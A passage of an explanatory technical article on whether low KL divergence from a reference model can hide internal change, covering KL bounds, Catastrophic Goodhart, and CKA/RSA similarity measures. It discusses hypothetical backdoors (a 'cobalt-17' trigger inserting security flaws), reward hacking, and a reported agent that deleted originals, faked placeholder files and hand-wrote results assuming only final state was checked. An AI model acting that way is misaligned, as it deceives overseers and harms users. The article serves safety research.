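# Can a small output divergence from the reference model hide large internal change?

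## The KL penalty and what it leaves unmeasured

Developers often add a KL penalty to the training objective when they train a language model further. The penalty lowers the model's reward in proportion to how far its output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, a frozen earlier version. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference between the two probability distributions. It is zero only when they are identical, and its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

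The KL penalty depends only on output probabilities. Two models can compute similar outputs in different ways, so a low KL divergence alone doesn't show how much training has changed a model's internals.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in turn then transforms these vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The model's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations it computes there. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, has 43 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, so each layer works on 4,096 numbers per token.

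After the last layer the model multiplies the final representation $h$ by one more matrix, the unembedding $W$. The product $z = Wh$ holds one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training changes the weights, meaning the numbers in $W$ and in all the layers, but they stay fixed while the model runs. Activations differ from prompt to prompt. Weights and activations affect the output only through $z$, and the KL penalty is computed from $z$.

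Training usually starts with pretraining on a large body of text, which produces a base model, followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on fixed example answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as the answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests listed in *Sparsity Curse* (2026).

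Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the reference model's probabilities as the baseline for both. It needs no reward model or newly generated answers. Developers combine these methods, so "the model before training" can mean several different checkpoints. For example, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes how the open model Olmo-3-7B-Think went through SFT, DPO and RLVR.

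### The objective

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, give the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model in training, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that this model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The prompts come from a training collection $D$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, often the model as it stood after SFT. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. Written out, the divergence for one prompt is

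$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average is over the training prompts and the responses that the model in training writes to them. In the code given in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the trained model generates a response, both models assign log-probabilities to its tokens, and the difference between those log-probabilities is the estimate. The reference model generates no responses, so the sample never includes a response that the reference model would often have given but the trained model has stopped giving.

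Divergence from the reference model adds up over the tokens of a response, so whether it is small depends on whether it is measured per token or per response. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. The objective uses the reverse KL, which puts the trained model first and averages over its responses. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages over the reference model's responses instead. If the reference model gives the only two possible responses probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and training moves both to 0.5, the reverse KL is 1.61 nats and the forward KL is 0.64. If training instead moves them from 0.5 each to 0.99 and 0.01, the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. The reverse KL thus penalises the trained model more for starting to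 do what the reference rarely did than for giving up what the reference often did. Liu and colleagues note that RLHF rarely uses the forward KL because it is hard to estimate from samples of the model in training. SFT does minimise a forward KL, as Lambert shows, but relative to the example answers rather than the reference model.

For a fixed reward and a positive $\beta$, the objective has a known best solution:

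$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Training should take the reference model's distribution and tilt it towards high-reward responses, slightly when $\beta$ is large and steeply when it is small. The solution is a distribution over responses. It contains no representations and no weights, so two networks that both produce $\pi_\star$ score exactly the same under the objective, however different they are inside.

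The KL penalty does not always restrain the model as strongly as its formula suggests. PPO, the older of the two main algorithms, subtracts the log-probability difference from the reward. GRPO, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant algorithm for RLVR, puts a different estimate of the same divergence directly into the loss. Liu and colleagues found that the force of the PPO penalty grows with $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so it is 2.3 when a response becomes ten times more probable and 6.9 when it becomes a thousand times more probable. The force of the GRPO penalty is $1 - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, or 0.9 and 0.999 for the same changes, so it hardly increases after the first tenfold rise. Two developers who report a KL penalty with the same $\beta$ may therefore be restraining their models quite differently.

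### Why developers use it, and why some have stopped

The original reason for the KL penalty is that a reward model only approximates human judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained to maximise the reward model's score without restraint may exploit its errors. Lambert lists examples such as readable mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers, repeated text, sudden changes of language, and too many special characters. The reference model rarely writes any of this, so staying near it is an easy defence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, adds that the reference model has fluency and instruction-following ability from earlier training, which the reward may not cover at all.

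The first RLHF experiments on language models, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, set a target KL. A controller raised $\beta$ when the model exceeded the target and lowered it when the model fell below, by at most 2% at a time. Developers later moved to small fixed values of $\beta$. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common setting in RLVR and treats $\beta = 1$ as a stress test.

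Many reasoning recipes now have no KL term. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system, argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began, so the restriction serves no purpose. Its reward also came from a rule that checks the final answer, so there was no reward model to exploit. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing the term common practice and reports neither over-optimisation nor instability as a result. *GLM-5* (2026) drops it "to accelerate RL improvement". *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for models that work through a computer's command line, sets $\beta$ to zero. Lambert, who worked on that project, reports in *Lecture 10* that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward.

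The case for dropping the KL penalty is weaker outside the task being trained. *APO* (2025) compared runs with and without the penalty on models that take images as well as text. The model trained without it reasoned better at most steps, but began to decline while the penalised model was still improving. The penalised model did better on general benchmarks throughout. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which reward rises steadily, divergence from the reference climbs without limit and scores on held-out problems fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a $\beta$ of at least 0.001. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek varied the penalty's strength by domain, using a weak penalty or none for subjects such as mathematics. Lambert writes that most implementations of RLHF proper still include the penalty as of 2026.

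Practitioners often track KL during training even when they have dropped the penalty. A very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model, but a rising curve is harder to interpret. Lambert shows a run with $\beta = 0$ whose divergence rises and then fluctuates, and calls the curve's shape healthy, although the failure in *What Broke & Why* also begins with rising divergence and rising reward. Distinguishing the two cases requires held-out scores.

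The same log-probability difference is also used as a training objective in its own right. GLM-5's final training stage samples from the model and rewards it for matching its own earlier checkpoints, token by token, to recover skills that later stages had eroded. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces its last mixed stage of reinforcement learning with a similar method, on-policy distillation. The only goal of such a stage is to match outputs, so if similar outputs can hide different internals, the problem applies here at least as much as under a penalty.

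Whether the KL figure is low also depends on which reference model the developer used. Some recipes refresh the reference during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes one that uses a running average of the model's recent weights. After several refreshes, a model can be close to its current reference but far from the one it started with.

### Outputs, untested prompts and internals

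Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics problems and finds a low KL divergence from the reference model. That number measures how much the two models' outputs differ on those problems, on average. It does not directly measure differences on other prompts, such as a question about medication or a long session with access to someone's files. It also does not measure changes to the weights, or to the activations on any prompt.

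A KL figure measured on one set of prompts can give some evidence about outputs on others, because the same weights produce all of them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, whose work Lambert summarises, trained models on a new task and found that divergence from the initial model, measured only on that task, closely tracked how much the model forgot of its old ones ($R^2 = 0.96$). But forgetting here means a fall in performance on earlier tasks, and a behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances might not change those scores.

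Some changes to a model's weights might not alter its response to any prompt. Users would never notice them, but a researcher's monitoring tool that reads the old representations might stop working. Other changes might leave responses the same on every prompt the developer tried but alter them on other prompts. These are the changes that worry people who work on safety, who have names for two kinds of them.

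A latent disposition is a tendency that training gives a model but ordinary prompts do not reveal. Ivison and colleagues observed a possible example in their trained model. While working on a task with financial documents, it accidentally deleted the originals, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results table by hand, reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state. Prompts on which nothing goes wrong would not reveal such a tendency. Ivison and colleagues leave open whether their training caused it. If the model would have done the same before that training, this is not an example of a latent disposition.

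A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs unless the prompt includes the string "cobalt-17", in which case it inserts a security flaw. On prompts without the string, its output probabilities could match the reference model's almost exactly. The flaw adds nothing to the measured KL divergence unless the prompts used to measure it include the string.

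Even if a small output divergence can accompany large internal change in principle, it may not do so in models as developers actually train them. Training starts from the reference model's weights, or from weights close to them, and moves in small steps rather than picking at random among all the networks with nearly the same outputs. Common RLVR algorithms also use clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that even without a KL term, clipping keeps the divergence of each step small, and that this in turn limits how far the weights move. The bound is for a single step, and a training run has hundreds or thousands of them, so researchers have to measure the cumulative internal change, using probes or scores such as CKA and RSA that compare two models' representations.

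## What a small average divergence guarantees about behaviour

A low KL divergence limits how far a model's outputs can have moved, and a few short calculations show by how much. The limit is fairly tight for things the model does often, but loose for rare responses and even looser for rare prompts, which is where a latent disposition or backdoor would be.

### Tokens and whole responses

Write $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of a response and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it. The chain rule for KL divergence is

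$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The divergence of a whole response is the sum, over all positions, of the expected next-token divergence, where the expectation is over prefixes sampled from the trained model.

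The bounds below all use the total divergence over the response. A per-token average doesn't show where the divergence falls. Suppose a model diverges from the reference model by 10 nats on the first token of a 10,000-token response, then continues exactly as the reference model would after that token. Its average is 0.001 nats per token, the same as for a model that differs imperceptibly at every position. But 10 nats is enough for the model to always choose a first token that the reference model would choose once in 22,000 times, and the rest of the response depends on that token.

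Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observed something close to this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They trained an agent built on the language model Mixtral-8x7B to play a teacher, and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral itself played the student and also served as the reference model. Total KL divergence was capped for each 256-token conversation. With a cap of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages, because once a conversation has gone silent, the reference model also assigns a high probability to further silence. With a cap of 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably.

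Cohen and colleagues then made the conversations longer without raising the total KL budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. Empty messages stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat budget and became more frequent under the 20-nat budget. For this reason, they recommend that developers think in terms of total KL.

### What the total rules out

Pinsker's inequality turns a total into a guarantee about behaviour. For any set $A$ of responses, such as all programs with a security flaw,

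$$\big|\pi_\theta(A \mid x) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats on a prompt limits the change in any event's probability to 0.1. If the reference model writes flawed code 30% of the time on that prompt, the trained model does so between 20% and 40% of the time. This limit holds whichever model comes first in the divergence.

This is a strong guarantee, but few long responses qualify for it. Keeping the total to 0.02 nats over 10,000 tokens requires an average of at most two millionths of a nat per token. Once the total reaches 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much behaviour can change.

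For rare events a sharper bound exists. Sort all responses into two outcomes, those in $A$ and those outside it. Merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence, so if the reference model gives $A$ probability $q$ and the trained model gives it $p$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \ge p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For a response that the reference model gives once in a million times, the minimum costs are:

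| Probability after training | Minimum KL on that prompt (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.06 |
| 1 in 2 | 6.2 |
| Certain | 13.8 |

Making the response certain requires a large divergence, but making it ten thousand times more common requires only 0.08 nats. If a coding assistant answers a million similar requests a day, that increase would take it from one flawed program a day to ten thousand. The table's lower bounds can't be raised, because a model reaches them exactly when it multiplies the probability of every response in $A$ by one factor and of every other response by another.

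Losing a behaviour can require even less divergence. If the reference model adds a useful warning to 1% of its answers, a trained model can drop the warning altogether with a divergence of 0.01 nats.

A small increase in a rare behaviour adds little to the average divergence, and sampling makes that addition hard to measure. The response whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred does not appear in 99 samples out of 100, and for each of those samples training code records a log-probability difference of about −0.01. In the remaining sample the difference is +9.2. The true average is 0.08, but a developer who draws a few dozen samples will often get a slightly negative estimate, even though the divergence itself can't be negative.

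### Rare prompts

So far the prompt has been fixed. The KL penalty also averages over prompts, and there the arithmetic is much more lenient. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger "cobalt-17", and on those prompts the trained model diverges from the reference by 100 nats. That is enough to make certain a response to which the reference model gives a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The average over all prompts rises by

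$$10^{-6} \times 100 = 0.0001 \text{ nats}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.04, the objective falls by four millionths of a reward point.

Even this tiny penalty applies only if training samples the trigger. A run that draws 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of never drawing it. The two models are then never compared on a response to the trigger, so it adds nothing to the measured divergence or the gradient. The model's response to the trigger can still change, but the penalty does not directly counteract the change. If the training set contains no prompts with the trigger, such prompts have exactly zero weight in the objective.

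*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of Pinsker's inequality for averages over prompts. If $D$ is the average divergence on a chosen set of reference prompts, the average increase in the probability of undesirable outputs on those prompts is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. In the trigger example, an average of 0.0001 nats guarantees that bad outputs have become at most 0.7 percentage points more likely on average. The actual increase is about 0.0001 percentage points, all of it on prompts with the trigger, where the bad output is now certain. The bound therefore holds but does not rule out the backdoor. Experiments on backdoored models can test whether a real network can change so much on one kind of prompt and so little on the rest.

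### Catastrophic Goodhart

These calculations show what behaviour is possible at a small divergence, but not whether training favours it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a condition under which it does. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

The reward $U$ that training maximises is the sum of the true utility $V$, which is what the developers want, and an error $X$, so $U = V + X$. What a small average divergence guarantees depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare among the reference model's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$, written $\bar F(t)$, falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$. Wealth and financial returns are heavy-tailed. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution,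 this probability falls at least exponentially fast.

The theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$ some policy has an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$. A policy here is just a model seen as a rule for choosing tokens. The proof constructs one. Pick a high threshold $t$, and raise the total probability of all responses with reward above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving their relative proportions alone. These responses are each worth more than $t$, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average. The cost is at most about

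$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

For a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the reference model exceeds a reward of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and training raises the average reward by 100 points by making responses above some threshold more common. If the threshold is 10,000, those responses must go from a probability of $10^{-12}$ to 1 in 100, which produces a divergence of 0.22 nats. If the threshold is a million, they need to appear only once in 10,000 times, and the divergence falls to 0.003 nats. If the probability instead fell exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, the same increase would require a divergence of about 100 nats at either threshold.

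Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true utility is light-tailed, its average can't move far when the divergence is small. Together, the two results mean that reward can grow without limit while average utility stays close to the reference model's. "Catastrophic" here means that training did not improve utility, which is milder than the word suggests. But if utility is heavy-tailed, so that a few responses could do enormous harm, a small KL divergence does not limit the expected harm. The forum version of the work, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, notes that utility could then go to minus infinity.

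The extension to language models assumes that each action only adds a token to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, so the proof does not cover an agent whose tools return unpredictable results. The theorem does not require error and utility to be independent, but the more hopeful companion result does. If both are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's utility grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

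Real reward models mostly seem not to meet the heavy-tail condition. Strictly, none can, because a model with a finite context has finitely many possible inputs and so a highest reward. But rewards could still look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach, which is what matters in practice. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, one of 1.4 billion parameters and one of 7 billion, and scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores looked approximately normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

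They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model overrates. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 points of reward, which is very little for so large a divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so better ones may exist.

The theorem also shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow. They are more worried about runs that hold KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because the model can then raise its reward further by making its rare cheats more extreme. The theorem doesn't apply when the reward is bounded, as it is with the pass-or-fail checks of RLVR.

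The optimal policy can still cheat when the reward is bounded and divergence is penalised. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but one in a million of its responses fools the checker and receives a reward of 1. Making that response certain requires a divergence of 13.8 nats, which at $\beta = 0.04$ carries a penalty of only 0.55, so the optimal policy cheats almost every time. Light tails do not prevent over-optimisation in RLHF either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true performance falls when a model optimises a learned reward too far, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because high-error responses also tend to be bad.

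Exploiting a reward model may also create the heavy tails that ordinary prompts lack. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, under a KL penalty, to find token sequences that a reward model overrates. The upper tail of the reward distribution grew heavier. The training reward kept rising, but the scores from a second reward model, not used in training, rose at first and then fell.

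### How much safety work the penalty does

Researchers have argued about these limits mainly on forums. In support of the penalty, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* points out that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score highly, and that language models seem to do so less. The post traces a series of training algorithms that increasingly limit how far a model's distribution over actions can move. A model trained this way should not blow up a building to get someone out quickly, even for a high reward, unless similar strategies have worked for it before.

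*RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* makes a more principled argument. The optimum of the penalised objective has the form of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring text. For example, a model rewarded for mentioning Paris mentioned it as often as possible, although a single mention earned the full reward. In the comments, one researcher called staying near the original distribution a hack, useful mostly for continued exploration and for changing the model slowly enough that the reward model can keep up. Another replied that if people never learn to give good feedback on complex tasks, staying close to existing data is an important defence against optimising bad feedback.

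Experiments on forgetting give the case some support, at least for broad losses of ability. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends towards those with low KL divergence, and that it preserves old abilities better than SFT.

The main objection on the forum is that the penalty works at the level of sentences. One commenter argued that it keeps the text natural but hardly restrains long-term plans, so a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. The chain rule supports this. A plan made of ordinary sentences needs only a few unusual choices, so the average divergence per token can stay small. For example, if the reference model takes a shortcut on 5% of hard tasks, a model that takes it every time diverges by 3 nats on those tasks, or 0.0003 nats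 per token over a 10,000-token response.

The reference model is another difficulty. Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps very unlikely outcomes very unlikely, and a finite divergence does keep an impossible outcome impossible. But language models give almost nothing a probability of zero. Suppose trusted people never do some harmful thing, while a reference model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A trained model that copies the reference exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

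Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised reference model, which imitates people by weighing every computable explanation of their behaviour. In an unprecedented situation, this model still gives non-negligible probability to simple behaviours that the people would never choose. A policy can therefore wait for an unprecedented event and then pursue nearly maximal reward, with a KL divergence that depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the goal. That divergence grows extremely slowly with more training data. No real model imitates people this way, and the silent teacher's behaviour is mild and only suggestive of the predicted failure.

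Resetting the reference model during training also weakens the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that training in $k$ rounds, with the reference reset to the latest model after each one, has the same optimum as a single round with penalty coefficient $\beta/k$. In practice, however, the runs with resets reached a higher true reward than a single round did.

On this evidence, the penalty guards reasonably well against broad changes in a model's behaviour, but only weakly against harm that the model does rarely or through a few well-placed decisions.

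### Maxima, quantiles and chosen prompts

Some of the weakness comes from averaging and can be reduced by limiting another statistic, such as the largest ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all responses. If no response may become more than ten times as likely, a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most one in 100,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* proposes such a cap for heavy-tailed errors and compares it to a quantiliser, a system that chooses at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of a trusted model's outputs. However, nobody can check the ratio for every possible long response, and the largest ratio in a sample may be far below the true maximum.

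Rényi divergence is a compromise between the average and the maximum:

$$D_\alpha(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ becomes KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as $\alpha$ grows without limit. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred requires at least 0.08 nats of KL, but 4.6 at order 2 and 9.2 in the limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed bound on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

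Another experiment compared KL and Rényi penalties after raising a reward model's scores to powers of up to ten, which made their distribution heavy-tailed without changing the ranking of responses. Scores from a stronger, independent reward model rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. However, all runs used the same penalty coefficient, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

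A Rényi penalty averaged over prompts still misses rare prompts. The 99.9th percentile of divergence across prompts would expose a large change on one prompt in 500, but not on one in a million. A sample of a million randomly drawn prompts has a 63% chance of including a one-in-a-million trigger, so the maximum divergence over that sample could still miss it. Cohen and colleagues define their penalty as a maximum over everything the agent might observe, which covers rare prompts in theory, but no developer can compute it for a language model.

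Developers can more practically measure divergence on prompts chosen for their importance, such as medical questions or tasks with access to private files. Jung and colleagues select fine-tuning data while limiting divergence on a reference set that the developer specifies. In tests that included programming and medical questions, this reduced unwanted changes in the chosen behaviours, and the model still improved at its target task. If one reference prompt in a hundred contained "cobalt-17", the 100-nat divergence would raise the average by one nat, which would be impossible to overlook. But the developer would have to know or at least suspect the trigger to include it in the reference set.

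## How CKA and RSA measure internal change, and where they mislead

To measure how much training has changed a model's internals, researchers run the same inputs through the reference model and the trained model, record the representations at a given layer and compute a similarity score. Many of these scores were designed to compare separately trained networks, where neuron 12 in one network has no counterpart in the other, so they compare how each model arranges the inputs relative to one another. Every such score discards some information about the representations, so it can be high despite a large change or low when the change is harmless.

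### Linear CKA

Suppose a researcher records one layer's activations on $n$ prompts. The matrix $X$ holds the reference model's activations, with a row for each prompt and a column for each neuron, and $Y$ holds the trained model's. After subtracting each column's mean, the researcher computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed this score for comparing neural networks. They also tried a nonlinear version, but it gave similar results in most experiments, and the linear one became standard.

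Equivalently, linear CKA is the cosine similarity between two $n \times n$ tables, one for each model. Each table contains the dot products between every two prompts' centred representations. CKA is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other, and 0 when no feature in one model correlates with any feature in the other.

### RSA, CCA and nearest-neighbour scores

RSA, which comes from neuroscience, compares the distances between inputs in one model with the distances between the same inputs in another. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) defines the distance between two inputs as one minus the Pearson correlation of their activation vectors. Each model has one distance for every pair of inputs, so 1,000 sentences give 499,500 distances per model. The RSA score is the Spearman correlation between the two models' lists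 of distances, so it depends only on how the distances rank.

For example, three prompts A, B and C might have distances of 0.1 (AB), 0.7 (AC) and 0.8 (BC) in the reference model. If training changes these to 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95, their order stays the same and RSA is 1. If training instead changes only AB, to 0.9, the closest pair becomes the most distant and RSA falls to −0.5.

CCA finds a weighted sum of one model's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with those already found, and repeats this until no dimensions remain. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

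Nearest-neighbour scores concern only inputs that lie close together. The mutual nearest-neighbour score finds each input's $k$ closest inputs in each model and averages the share that the two sets have in common. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) defines CKNNA, which computes CKA's sum only over pairs that are near neighbours in both models and becomes ordinary CKA when $k$ covers the whole sample. An older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared differences that remain.

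The table shows which transformations of one representation always leave each score the same.

| Measure | Rotation | Scaling everything equally | Stretching one direction | Changing distances but not their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
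| Procrustes, normalised | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| CKNNA | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |

The entries in RSA's dissimilarity matrix depend on the choice of distance. Correlation distance subtracts each vector's average over its neurons, and a rotation can change that average. For this reason, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes RSA as sensitive to rotation.

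Adding the same vector to every representation also leaves CKA, CCA and Euclidean RSA unchanged. So if alignment training moved every prompt's representation by the same amount along a concept direction for compliance, all three measures would show no change.

Researchers disagree about whether a score should change when training stretches a representation along one direction. Some would ignore the stretching because the next layer can undo any invertible linear transformation, leaving the output the same. Identifiability theorems support this view by showing that, under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs have final representations that differ only by such a transformation. Kornblith and colleagues object that gradient descent is sensitive to scale, and that the same directions tend to be large in separately trained networks. They also prove that if a score is unaffected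 by every invertible linear transformation, it gives the same result for all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. CCA is such a score, so it would need well over 4,096 prompts for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 4,096 dimensions.

### Three worked examples

A rotation can break a probe without lowering CKA. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one active when a request is harmful and the other when it is in French. Training rotates the representation by 90 degrees, so the second neuron now encodes harmfulness and the first encodes language, with its sign reversed. The next layer's weights change to compensate. The outputs and the distances between prompts stay the same, so CKA stays at 1. But a probe that used the first neuron to detect harmfulness now detects language instead. If the two properties are unrelated and half the requests are harmful,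 the probe does no better than chance.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) takes a CKA of 1 to mean that fine-tuning left the layer's representation unchanged, but this example contradicts that. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) explains that a pure rotation would keep CKA near 1 no matter how far the cosine similarity between old and new vectors fell. In this example, that cosine is zero for every prompt. Because a further-trained model starts with its reference's coordinates, researchers can also compare the two models' vectors directly, which wouldn't be useful for two networks trained separately.

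**A new small feature.** Suppose the reference model's layer varies along a single direction with variance 1, and training adds an uncorrelated feature with variance 0.1. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}} = 0.995$$

CKA depends on squared variances, so a new feature with a tenth of the old one's variance contributes only a hundredth as much. Even a new feature with the same variance as the old one would lower CKA only to 0.71. The squared Procrustes distance, which runs from 0 to 2 for normalised representations, is 0.09 for the smaller feature. That feature could still matter a great deal, for example if it encodes whether the model is being tested and later layers can read it easily.

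**A stretch that the unembedding reverses.** Now suppose the final representation has 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance. Training multiplies one of them by ten and divides the matching column of the unembedding by ten. The logits are exactly what they were, so the KL divergence is zero on every possible prompt. But

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{10^2 + 99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{10^4 + 99}} \approx 0.20$$

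The stretched feature dominates the trained model's table of dot products, whereas all hundred features contributed equally in the reference model. CCA still gives a similarity of 1. A researcher who saw only the CKA score might conclude that identical outputs hid a drastic internal change, when only the scale of one feature had changed.

### Does the score follow function?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether such small-feature failures occur in real networks. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components (the uncorrelated directions along which activations vary), starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a probe to tell positive from negative sentences. They counted a change as detectable once the measured distance between the damaged and original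 representations exceeded the distance between those of two BERTs trained from different random seeds.

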